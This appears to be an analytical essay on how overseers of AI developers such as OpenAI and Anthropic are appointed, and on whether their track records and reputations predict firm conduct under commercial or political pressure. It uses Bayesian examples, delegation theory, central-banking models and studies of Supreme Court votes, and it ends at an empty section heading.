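# Choosing people to oversee AI developers: do vetting and track records predict conduct under pressure?

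## Who oversees AI developers and how they are appointed

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have overseers whose job is to check what the company does. Some overseers are part of the company's own structure, as directors, trustees, safety committee members or safety officers. Others work for governments and run the bodies that test new models. A board, a group of sitting trustees or a government department may appoint them. Appointers usually vet candidates first by looking into their past work, financial interests, personal ties and opinions. The announcement that follows usually focuses on the appointee's distinguished career.

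Suppose a person with such a career has a say in whether a new model is released, and the test results worry her. The executives want to release it anyway because a rival has just launched something similar, or government officials want the results kept quiet. Does anything her appointer knew about her indicate what she will do? AI developers have had overseers for only a few years, so most of the evidence is about judges, regulators, central bankers and the directors of ordinary companies.

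The question got more attention in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at the company actually has the power to say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. He had in mind the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

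### What each post can stop

Directors have the strongest formal power over a company. The board picks the chief executive and oversees the leadership, as Anthropic explained when it introduced its trust in 2023, and the leadership hires everybody else. A majority of directors can therefore hold back a model or replace the executive who wants to release it, but a single director can only argue, vote or resign. Ordinary company law also gives directors reason to favour shareholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them, and many companies pay directors partly in shares. Stock exchange rules call for some independent directors, who have no job at the company and no business tie to it that the rules count as compromising. This independence is meant to protect shareholders from management and was never intended to protect the public from decisions that favour shareholders.

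OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Each company's directors weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the public purpose in its charter. The directors can therefore lawfully choose caution even when it costs shareholders money. But the public cannot elect or remove them, or sue them for choosing not to be cautious.

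Trustees oversee a company less directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the company's board and advises its leadership. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites Anthropic's share-sale prospectus. Trustees who object to a release have to persuade the directors they elected to act, or replace them with others who will, which could take longer than the release itself.

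A seat on a safety committee can mean almost anything, because the powers depend on the document that set the committee up. The one that OpenAI (2024) formed in May of that year made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four original members, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too, made up of two directors according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

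Company safety officers are employees whom management hires, pays and can dismiss. They have only the authority that company policy gives them. If the policy requires an officer's signature before launch, the officer can at least delay the launch, but otherwise the officer's role is advisory.

The post of head of a government testing body is attractive because its holder does not answer to anyone at the company. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its staff evaluate frontier models, the most advanced ones, including for abilities that bear on national security. The department set up CAISI to test models and work on standards but gave it no licensing power, so its head can find and report a danger but cannot stop a release.

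### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. It also holds a large equity stake in the company, which gains value when the company does. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board that covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano as a voting member of both the committee and the Foundation's board. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked for CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to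 its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the company's board too, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only an observer there, who can speak but not vote.

He also kept his government post as a senior technical adviser. To manage the conflict of interest, he agreed to recuse himself, taking no part at CAISI in anything that concerns OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. Because the recusal covers all model evaluations, CAISI, a testing body, can no longer use one of its better-known experts for testing.

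Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the SSC as having final authority over new releases. How long that authority lasts depends partly on commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A commentator Fortune (2026) interviewed said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement, should the structure make it harder to sell shares at a good price.

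### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original schedule, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board had grown to seven directors by the time the trustees' picks became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined as the fourth director the trustees had chosen.

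Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trustees had chosen, resigned in May. In October *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a review of the company's charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found his seat still empty, which left the trustees' choices with three of the six occupied seats. The charter lets the chief executive break ties, so for a time Dario Amodei, who holds that post, would have decided any vote that split the trustees' directors from the rest, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter.

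The charter then changed for the share sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, provides that directors chosen by the trustees will make up a majority of the *authorised* seats, which include empty ones. It also gives the seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Those matters include electing the directors whom the trustees do not choose, so the founders in effect choose the rest of the board.

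Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has a voice in choosing the people who check it. Trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service.

UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four trustees serving after the latest appointment, in October 2026. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's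 supreme court, had been a trustee from January until he left to become an Anthropic executive. The pool of overseers is small, and Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees in 2023, now sits on OpenAI's committee.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included these "failsafe" provisions because it considered the design an experiment that might need repair. loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

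### CAISI, and the posts compared

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency inside the Commerce Department, so its head answers to political appointees. The heads of some American agencies have removal protection, meaning they can be dismissed only for specified causes or by a specified body. The head of CAISI has no comparable protection, and the department replaced the director in 2026. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they have a waiver or an exemption.

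| Post | Who appoints | For how long | Who can remove | Financial stake | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI company director | OpenAI Foundation | No fixed term announced | The Foundation | No general ban announced; the Foundation itself owns a large stake | With a majority: hold back a model, replace the chief executive |
| OpenAI SSC member | The Foundation's board | No fixed term announced | The Foundation's board | As above | With the committee: require a release to stop |
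| Anthropic trustee (LTBT) | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | One year | Fellow trustees, by not re-electing; stockholder supermajorities can change the trust itself | No equity; pay for time and service only | Elect and remove a board majority; advise; receive notice of certain major actions |
| Anthropic director chosen by the LTBT | The trustees | Staggered three-year terms, but only once most co-founders have gone | The trustees | The published ban on equity concerns trustees | With a majority: hold back a model, replace the chief executive |
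| Head of CAISI | Commerce Department | No fixed term | Commerce Department | Federal conflict-of-interest law applies | Test models and report; no licensing power |

The "notice" in the trustees' row means that Anthropic has to tell the trustees in advance about certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring most of its shares. The trustees can't veto those steps, but the notice gives them time to act through their directors.

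### Competence, direction and firmness

An appointer may want to predict a candidate's competence, direction and firmness, which announcements tend not to distinguish. Competence is the ability to understand the problem, for instance by noticing from test results that the testers missed something. Direction is the way the candidate's judgement leans when the facts are open to dispute, including how much risk she thinks is acceptable in a release and whose interests she thinks count. Firmness is whether she acts on her judgement when doing so would hurt her own interests.

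An overseer can have technical skill, good judgement or firmness without having the others. A brilliant engineer may sincerely favour release every time. A committee member may think a model is too dangerous to release but vote for release anyway because everyone she respects in the room is doing so. Firmness is not a virtue by itself, since a firm overseer with poor judgement will stick to wrong decisions for longer.

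The evidence on Christiano is stronger for competence and direction than for firmness. He contributed foundational work to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. On direction, Jordan News reports that he has warned that AI could soon bring a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. On firmness, the Foundation called him "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. His public criticism supports that description, but voting to stop a colleague's product would have different consequences for him.

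Anthropic's appointers have looked for similar things. The board said it chose the first trustees for "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits, which covers firmness and competence but leaves direction mostly unstated. When Chris Liddell, a former White House official, became a director, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cited his "track record" of helping organisations get things right "when the stakes are highest". A track record is what a person has observably done in earlier decisions, rather than what they say. Amodei was using it as a predictor, something known before the appointment that is supposed to forecast conduct afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His complaint is about competence and perhaps direction, so a trustee's firmness would not be enough to answer it.

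### Pressure events

Overseers can show firmness only in decisions where they would lose money, position, allies or reputation by doing the job as mandated. Such a decision can be called a pressure event. A commercial example would be a safety committee voting on whether to hold back a model that failed a test, weeks before the company uses that model to attract buyers for its shares. A political example would be a CAISI director deciding whether to report a serious flaw in a model that the White House has just praised. Approving a model that everyone agrees is safe doesn't qualify, and neither does blocking one that the company had already decided to drop.

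What overseers can lose depends on their post. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to lose, but they come up for re-election every year. A safety officer can lose a salary and often unvested shares. The head of CAISI can lose the job.

The commercial pressure at these companies is also unusually large. Anthropic went into its share sale with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz estimates that it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if its models sell. Anthropic did warn investors in its filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety.

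## What a record can and cannot reveal about behaviour under pressure

Most people face pressure only a few times in their careers, so an appointer usually has to judge a candidate on decisions in which the candidate had little to lose. Pliable people have no reason to act badly in such decisions. A director who would give way to an angry chief executive votes the same way as one who wouldn't, as long as the chief executive isn't angry. After ten quiet years on the same board, the two will have nearly identical records, and their colleagues will sincerely recommend both.

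### Ten calm decisions against one hard one

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much those quiet years should change our confidence that a candidate will act well under pressure. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for overseers of AI developers. Suppose 30% of candidates are firm and 70% are pliable. In a calm case, firm candidates act well 95% of the time and pliable ones 90%. Under pressure, firm candidates act well 80% of the time and pliable ones 20%.

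Take a candidate who has made ten good decisions in calm cases. A firm person manages that with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, and a pliable person with probability 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.349. Multiplying each figure by that group's share of the candidates gives:

firm with a perfect record: 0.30 × 0.599 ≈ 0.180

pliable with a perfect record: 0.70 × 0.349 ≈ 0.244

chance that this candidate is firm: 0.180 / (0.180 + 0.244) ≈ 42%

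So ten good decisions have moved the appointer from 30% to 42%. Now take a candidate about whom the appointer knows only one thing, a single good decision under pressure:

firm and acted well: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

pliable and acted well: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

chance that this candidate is firm: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63%

How much an appointer learns from a good decision depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of good conduct. That ratio is 4 under pressure (80/20) and only about 1.06 in calm times (95/90). An appointer would need to see 26 good decisions in calm times to learn as much as from one good decision under pressure.

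The appointer wants to know how a candidate will act the next time they are under pressure, and that forecast improves more slowly, because even firm people fail a fifth of the time.

| What the appointer knows | Chance the candidate is firm | Chance of acting well in the next pressure event |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 38% |
| Ten good calm decisions | 42% | 45% |
| One good decision under pressure | 63% | 58% |
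| Two good decisions under pressure | 87% | 72% |
| One bad decision under pressure | 10% | 26% |

Real records are less informative than this arithmetic suggests. It counts the ten calm decisions as separate pieces of evidence, but ten votes alongside the same agreeable colleagues are closer to one piece. It also assumes that firmness is a single trait, but someone who stands up to politicians may still find it very hard to disappoint friends.

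The appointer also has to know that the pressure was real. A person who resigned in protest may have had a better job waiting, and someone who publicly criticised a former employer may have lost nothing by it. If there is only an even chance that a good decision was made under pressure, it raises the probability that the candidate is firm to about 41% instead of 63%, slightly less than ten calm decisions would. Looking into what a candidate gave up at the time by making a decision is therefore much more useful than counting years of service.

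### Turning a correlation into a probability

Researchers usually measure a predictor and later conduct on continuous scales, rather than sorting people into firm and pliable, and report the correlation between the two, r, which ranges from -1 to 1. Few people know intuitively what an r of 0.3 means for a single appointment, so it helps to convert it into more familiar terms.

Assume that the predictor and conduct are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and any weighted sum of the two does as well. Then a candidate who is above the median on the predictor will be above the median in conduct with probability

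1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Conduct can be written as r times the predictor plus √(1 − r²) times an independent piece of luck. Plot the predictor against luck, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. Candidates above the median on the predictor fill a half-circle. Candidates above the median in conduct fill another half-circle, turned by the angle whose cosine is r. The two half-circles overlap across an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and dividing that by π gives the formula.

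| r | Chance that an above-median candidate shows above-median conduct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so using a predictor with r = 0.3 adds ten correct choices per hundred appointments. An r of 0.8 is rare in studies of human behaviour, although political scientists have found one that high for the votes of US Supreme Court justices in some kinds of case. Appointers can improve on the table's figures by being more selective, but with r = 0.3, a candidate who scores higher than 90% of the others on the predictor still has only about a 66% chance of above-median conduct.

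Being firmer than the median person is also a weaker standard than being firm enough. If nearly everybody gives way when billions of dollars are at stake, an overseer can be firmer than most and still give way.

### The people missing from the data

Nearly every study of overseers covers only people who got the job. Nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have behaved, and leaving them out can make the correlation between track record and conduct under pressure look stronger or weaker than it is.

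Suppose the correlation r between a predictor and later conduct is 0.5 among all candidates, but the appointer takes only the top tenth on the predictor. The appointees' scores are then similar, while luck varies among them as much as before, so r falls to about 0.23 within this group. A researcher who studied only the appointees might conclude that the predictor was hardly worth checking, although using it to reject the other 90% had already improved the appointees' expected conduct.

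Trade-offs in hiring can make a good record look useless or even harmful. An appointer may accept a thin record if the references are outstanding, and lukewarm references if the record is excellent. Among those appointed, people with thin records will then tend to have better references. If references also predict conduct, these people may behave as well as those with good records, or better.

Choosing appointees from the extremes can instead raise the correlation r above what it would be in a more ordinary group, because the appointees' views are more spread out. Presidents of opposing parties, for example, tend to choose judges with opposing views and pass over many people in the middle.

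Records of conduct in office have gaps too. Executives who expect a committee to block a product may never bring it to the committee, so a firm overseer can finish her term without a recorded refusal. Executives may bring far riskier proposals to overseers they expect to give in. Some overseers resign or lose their posts before the decision that would have tested them, and researchers who study only full terms miss them.

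### Choosing good people or rewarding good decisions

An appointer can try to predict how an overseer will behave, and can also reward or punish her afterwards. Political scientists have long argued about how these two methods interact. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) contrasted choosing good politicians with punishing poor performance. He called one person accountable to another if she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. By that definition, chief executives are accountable to boards, and boards to stockholders.

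Selection works only if candidates differ in ways the appointer can see beforehand. Sanctioning can work even if all candidates are alike, but only if the overseer wants to keep the post and the appointer can recognise a good decision.

It is often hard to tell from a record whether someone acted well. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes give a numerical example about governments in *Elections and Representation*. In good conditions the right policy brings citizens a benefit of 5, and in bad conditions the best available is 3. If voters know the conditions, they can demand the right amount, and a government that wants re-election will deliver it. If they don't know, they have to pick one standard for both conditions. If they demand 5 and conditions are bad, the government will lose office whatever it does, so it may as well serve its own interests. If they demand 3 and conditions are good, the government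 can deliver 3 and keep the other 2 for itself. The people who re-elect an AI developer's overseers are in much the same position. If a release turned out to be harmless, they may not be able to tell whether the overseer judged it well or was lucky.

The two methods can also conflict, because voters have only one vote to serve both. If they always choose whoever looks most promising, an incumbent who behaved well may still lose to a challenger, and so has less reason to behave well. Manin and colleagues described the extreme case, in which voters always expect the challenger to be better, so incumbents take what they can while in office, which makes the voters right about incumbents. Anthropic's trustees also have only one vote for both purposes when they decide each year whether to keep a colleague.

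Punishing misconduct and selecting better people don't have to conflict, though. If some people give in to temptation and others don't, dismissing somebody who gave in both punishes her and improves the group. Past conduct also helps with selection. Manin and colleagues cite evidence that an American president's past performance predicts his future performance well.

Sanctions push the overseer towards whatever the appointer wants when she decides about reappointment, and by then she may no longer want what the mandate requires. A head of CAISI who fears dismissal has a reason to report flaws while the Commerce Department wants to hear about them, but also a reason to keep quiet once it doesn't. Relying on selection carries less of this risk, because the appointer can't change an overseer's character after the appointment. But she needs to keep some power of removal to correct a poor choice.

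In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole modelled a trade-off in making public officials stand for re-election. It lets the public screen and discipline them, but it can also lead them to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. They called officials who face re-election "politicians" and those who don't "judges". Overseers who are supposed to refuse things their appointers want seem more like judges, so good oversight depends almost entirely on choosing them well.

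### The overseer's next job

Even an overseer whom nobody can dismiss may care about their next job. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) sets out the standard model of career concerns, the motives people have because their work now affects the offers they get later. In the model, a manager's results are the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the results. Nobody knows the manager's ability at the outset, including the manager, and pay depends on what employers currently believe about it. The manager therefore works hard to look able, even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them, but a manager who slacked would look less able than he is. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the mathematics and finds the results qualitatively unchanged.

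The incentive to impress employers fades as they learn about a person. If the first year's results and employers' initial beliefs are equally reliable, the first result gets a weight of one half when employers revise their opinion, and the tenth gets one eleventh. Somebody with a long public record therefore has little to gain by impressing people further and little to lose from one unpopular decision. That is an argument for appointing people late in their careers. It also means good conduct early in a career may partly reflect an ambition the candidate no longer has.

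Holmström found that career motives can do harm as well as good, depending on how closely the manager's interest in his reputation matches the firm's interests. For an overseer, the match depends on who might hire her next. She may want to look cooperative if she hopes to work for an AI developer, whereas a reputation for candour may help her more if she hopes for a university chair or a judgeship. Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management shows that overseers can get jobs at developers, but not that the prospect of one influenced anything he did as a trustee.

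Studies of judges have found that the prospect of promotion changes how they vote. An appointer who expects to want a different decision later can use this without threatening anyone, by being known to promote agreeable people. To guard against her own future wishes, an appointer would have to limit the jobs an overseer can take afterwards, or choose people who don't want those jobs.

### Appointing an ally

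Most appointers look for someone who agrees with them. Political scientists call this the ally principle: a principal (the person delegating a decision) does best to choose the available agent whose goals are closest to her own. The usual models place everyone's preferred policy on a line. The agent knows more than the principal about what each policy will lead to and uses that knowledge to get the result he prefers, so she does better the closer his preferences are to hers.

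*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examines which assumptions such results need. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010), Bendor and Meirowitz found that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their goals, but can fail when some agents are more capable than others or lack information they need.

To see why, suppose the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the result and her ideal. Her average loss is then the square of the agent's bias plus the variance of his errors. An ally with no bias whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 gives her an average loss of 9. An expert with a bias of 2 whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gives her one of 4 + 1 = 5, so she should choose the expert. For an appointer at an AI developer, a candidate who shares her view of the risks but can't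 follow a technical evaluation may therefore be a worse choice than a competent one who is somewhat more relaxed, or more worried, than she is.

Bendor and Meirowitz also found that many results in this literature depend on an assumption that theorists had mostly ignored, namely that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent picks. That assumption fits AI releases badly, because keeping last year's model on sale is usually much more predictable than releasing a new one with unfamiliar abilities.

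Jo's own model adds an organisation beneath the appointee. A subordinate makes the first decision, and changing it takes the appointee time and effort. The subordinate can therefore move the result towards his own preference, as long as he stops short of what would make the appointee intervene. Suppose the principal's ideal is 0, the subordinate's is 5, and the appointee intervenes only if the result is more than 2 away from his own ideal. An appointee who shares the principal's ideal will let through a result of 2, while an appointee at -2 will let through a result of 0, which is what the principal wanted. The principal therefore does better with an appointee who disagrees with her in the opposite direction from the subordinate. If the employees who prepare a safety committee's papers lean towards release, a board that wants moderate caution may need a chair who is more cautious than the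 board.

These models also assume that the principal's goals are fixed, so they are least reassuring for an appointer whose goals may later change. Two candidates who agree with her now can give identical answers in an interview, even if they agree for different reasons. If one agrees because he shares her financial interests, his opinion may well change along with hers when the share price is at stake, and he would then be no check on her. The other, who reached the same view of the risks independently, may oppose her once she changes her mind.

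### Appointing someone stricter

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) gives a reason for deliberately choosing a central banker who disagrees with the government making the appointment. If a government promises low inflation and employers and workers set wages accordingly, it could then raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than it promised. But employers and workers expect this and set higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does has less desire to break the promise, so people expect lower inflation and get it.

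The drawback is that a strict central banker will hold inflation down and let employment swing too much when something like a jump in oil prices hits the economy. Rogoff concluded that the ideal appointee puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

In a simplified textbook model, the public cares equally about the square of inflation and the square of the gap between employment and its target, and the banker gives inflation w times the weight that the public gives it. Average inflation is then proportional to 1/w, while a share w/(1 + w) of each shock falls on employment, so a stricter banker lowers average inflation but lets shocks affect employment more. If the temptation to inflate and the typical shock are both 1, then, leaving out a constant that no banker can change, the public's loss is 1.5 with a banker who shares its preferences (w = 1), about 0.74 with one three times as strict,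 and 1.0 with one who cares only about inflation.

AI developers can be in a similar position. A promise to hold back dangerous models helps a company recruit researchers and reassure officials today, but next year the release it promised to hold back may be worth billions. An overseer who is stricter than the board makes the promise more believable, though one who would block every release would lose the benefits of the safe ones.

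Rogoff's argument works only if the appointer can tell how strict a candidate is and can't overrule or dismiss him when she regrets choosing him. She will regret it at times, because his job is to refuse things she will later want. If she can remove him when he refuses, employers and workers will expect her to, and his strictness gains her nothing. A strict appointee therefore needs protection from removal more than an agreeable one does.

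Later economists asked whether better instructions could replace a stricter person. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that they can in a simple case, where a change in employment doesn't persist from one period to the next. The government gives an ordinary banker an inflation target that is lower than the ideal by exactly the expected overshoot. Inflation is then right on average, and employment doesn't swing more than it should. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* finds that a strict banker is still worth having if the temptation to inflate varies unpredictably and the government can't write instructions for every situation. Decisions about new AI models look more like this second case, since nobody can list in advance everything a model might be able to do. A written rule about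 when to halt a release is useful for the dangers its drafters foresaw, but the choice of person matters most when a danger is one they didn't foresee.

### How successful chief executives get weaker boards

The discussion so far has assumed that the appointer is free to choose. In companies, the chief executive often has a say in who joins the board that is supposed to oversee him. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how this can still produce effective boards in many companies, and when it doesn't.

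In their model, the existing directors and the chief executive bargain, openly or tacitly, over who will fill each vacancy. More independent directors monitor him more closely. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible replacements. A run of good results raises the directors' opinion of him and makes him harder to replace. He prefers less monitoring, so he uses that power to get less independent directors. After poor results he has less bargaining power, and the next directors are likely to be more independent.

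In a later survey of the evidence, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, the economists Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) reported that boards do appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. They found no relation between a board's composition and the company's performance, although composition correlated with particular decisions, such as whether to replace the chief executive. Such correlations are hard to interpret because past performance helps determine who sits on the board.

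An appointer who may later want to restrain a chief executive has to choose directors before the pressure comes. Weak appointments are made in good years, when nobody can see much harm in them. A chief executive who has multiplied a company's revenue has shown that he can sell AI models, which is little evidence of how well he judges their dangers, yet his success gives him more bargaining power with the people who oversee both. OpenAI's staff and investors showed in November 2023 how much a company can stand to lose by dismissing a chief executive whom they consider irreplaceable.

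OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved the choice of directors to a separate body, which takes the formal decision out of this bargain. The chief executive can still influence the choice through the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, or through Anthropic's say in choosing new trustees.

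## Stated views as a predictor: the votes of judges

An appointer who wants an ally, or someone stricter than herself, has to judge a candidate's views before the candidate has the job. American presidents do this when they nominate justices to the US Supreme Court. The Senate confirms or rejects each nominee, and a confirmed justice can serve for life. Justices vote publicly on dozens of cases a year, often for decades, so researchers can compare what people expected of a nominee with how the nominee later voted.

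### Scoring nominees from editorials

Many political scientists believe that justices vote largely according to their own ideological values, a theory known as the attitudinal model. For a long time they couldn't test it properly, because they inferred a justice's values from her votes. If researchers call a justice liberal because she often votes for criminal defendants, they can't use her liberalism to explain those votes.

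In the early 1960s, Stuart Nagel asked judges whether they agreed with a list of political and social statements, and got 118 usable replies. The judges who gave more liberal answers also voted more liberally. David Danelski studied speeches that two justices, Pierce Butler and Louis Brandeis, had made before their nominations. Neither method would work for every nominee. As Segal (2017) pointed out in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, judges would be unlikely to answer such questions today, and many nominees have written little. Segal suggested that presidents may even choose nominees for that reason, and gave David Souter, nominated in 1990, as an example.

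In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Segal and Cover (1989) used newspaper editorials instead. They read editorials published between the nomination and the Senate's vote in two left-leaning papers, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and two right-leaning ones, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune. They classified each statement about the nominee's politics as liberal, moderate or conservative. The score is the liberal share of statements minus the conservative share, so it runs from -1 (unanimously conservative) to +1 (unanimously liberal). A nominee with six liberal, two moderate and two conservative statements would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Because the editorials came out before the nominee took the seat, the score doesn't depend on the votes it is used to predict.

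The score really measures a nominee's reputation. Editorial writers drew on the nominee's speeches, but also on earlier jobs and rulings and on what politicians and interest groups were saying. An appointer at an AI developer has similar material when she reads a candidate's essays and asks others about the candidate.

### How closely the votes followed

Researchers code a vote as liberal if it favours, for example, a criminal defendant, a person claiming a civil right, or a regulator against a business. They then correlate each justice's percentage of liberal votes with the score from the editorials. Segal collected the results of successive studies:

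| Justices | Votes | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 18, from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy | Civil liberties, 1953 to 1988 | 0.80 |
| 31, from Hugo Black to Clarence Thomas | Civil liberties, 1946 to 1992 | 0.69 |
| Those voting between 1953 and 1999 | Civil liberties | 0.76 |
| The eight serving just before the 2016 Term | All cases | 0.94 |

An r of 0.80 puts about 80% of nominees on the correct side of the median.

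The correlation fell to 0.69 when *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* (Segal, Epstein and colleagues, 1995) added eleven justices appointed by Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. For those eleven alone it was 0.47. Newspapers had written much less about them, and mostly about Roosevelt's New Deal and its economic policies. Robert Jackson got a perfect liberal score largely because of two statements about his loyalty to the New Deal. That score implied liberal votes in 66% of civil liberties cases, but he cast them in 40%, and his votes on economics were just as far from what his score implied. William Douglas got a moderate score partly because he had run the Securities and Exchange Commission so fairly that even the Wall Street Journal wrote about him in moderate terms. His score implied 54%, but he voted liberally 88% of the time.

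The 0.94 correlation is impressive, and seven of the eight justices behind it joined the Court after the 1989 study, so Segal and Cover can't have fitted their method to those justices' votes. But eight is a very small number. If the justices were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.99, so the rise from 0.80 could easily be luck.

Segal suggested that the higher correlation might be real because presidents no longer appoint people whose views are far from their own, interest groups give editorial writers more information, and newspapers publish more editorials about each nominee. More polarised appointments would also raise the correlation, even if the typical forecast error stayed the same.

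Segal and colleagues also made forecasts in advance, for Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, who had just joined the Court. Their equation for civil liberties cases was

percentage of liberal votes = 51.59 + 24.68 × score

For Breyer's score of -0.05, the equation predicts liberal votes 50% of the time. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) later reported that he took the liberal side in about 60% of 473 such cases between 1994 and 2004. An error of about ten points is normal for this equation, which was typically off by 13.5 points for the justices used to build it. It can distinguish a Thurgood Marshall from an Antonin Scalia, but it could easily rank two moderates in the wrong order.

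### Subjects on which the scores fail

Other researchers soon used the scores for all sorts of cases. Epstein and Mershon (1996) audited the scores in *Measuring Political Preferences* and advised against this wider use. Even for civil liberties, the scores worked well for the Court of 1969 to 1985, poorly for an earlier period that began in 1953, and unevenly for 1986 to 1991. They mostly did worse in other subjects. R² is the share of the variation between justices that a predictor accounts for, and it equals the square of r when there is only one predictor. Epstein and Mershon found an R² of 0.43 for civil liberties, 0.28 for cases about unions, 0.18 for economic activity, 0.12 for disputes between the states and the federal government, 0.04 for the powers of the courts, and zero for taxation.

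In 2003 Howard Gillman made a related complaint, that Segal and Harold Spaeth had tested the theory in their book on the cases where it worked best. He asked for the correlation across a random sample of all the Court's decisions. Segal and Spaeth responded by including every case except boundary disputes between states, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757.

This answers Gillman, but Epstein and Mershon's finding still holds. A justice's overall percentage pools a great many votes, many of them on civil liberties, so a few unpredictable tax votes hardly change it. An appointer who cares about one kind of decision needs to know how well a predictor works for that kind. For example, a candidate's reputation on AI and jobs may not predict how she would interpret an evaluation of a model's ability to help make weapons.

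Even a good forecast of someone's overall leaning can be a poor forecast of a single vote. Ginsburg voted liberally in about 60% of the Court's cases, almost exactly as her score predicted, but predicting a liberal vote every time would still have been wrong in about 40% of them. Editorials unanimously described Scalia as conservative, and he voted conservatively in almost 70% of cases. Some of the exceptions were cases on which liberals and conservatives agreed, so someone who read the briefs would have predicted more accurately. But an overseer of an AI developer may cast only one or two votes that matter, and a correlation calculated from whole careers makes those votes look more predictable than they are.

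### Adding a political record

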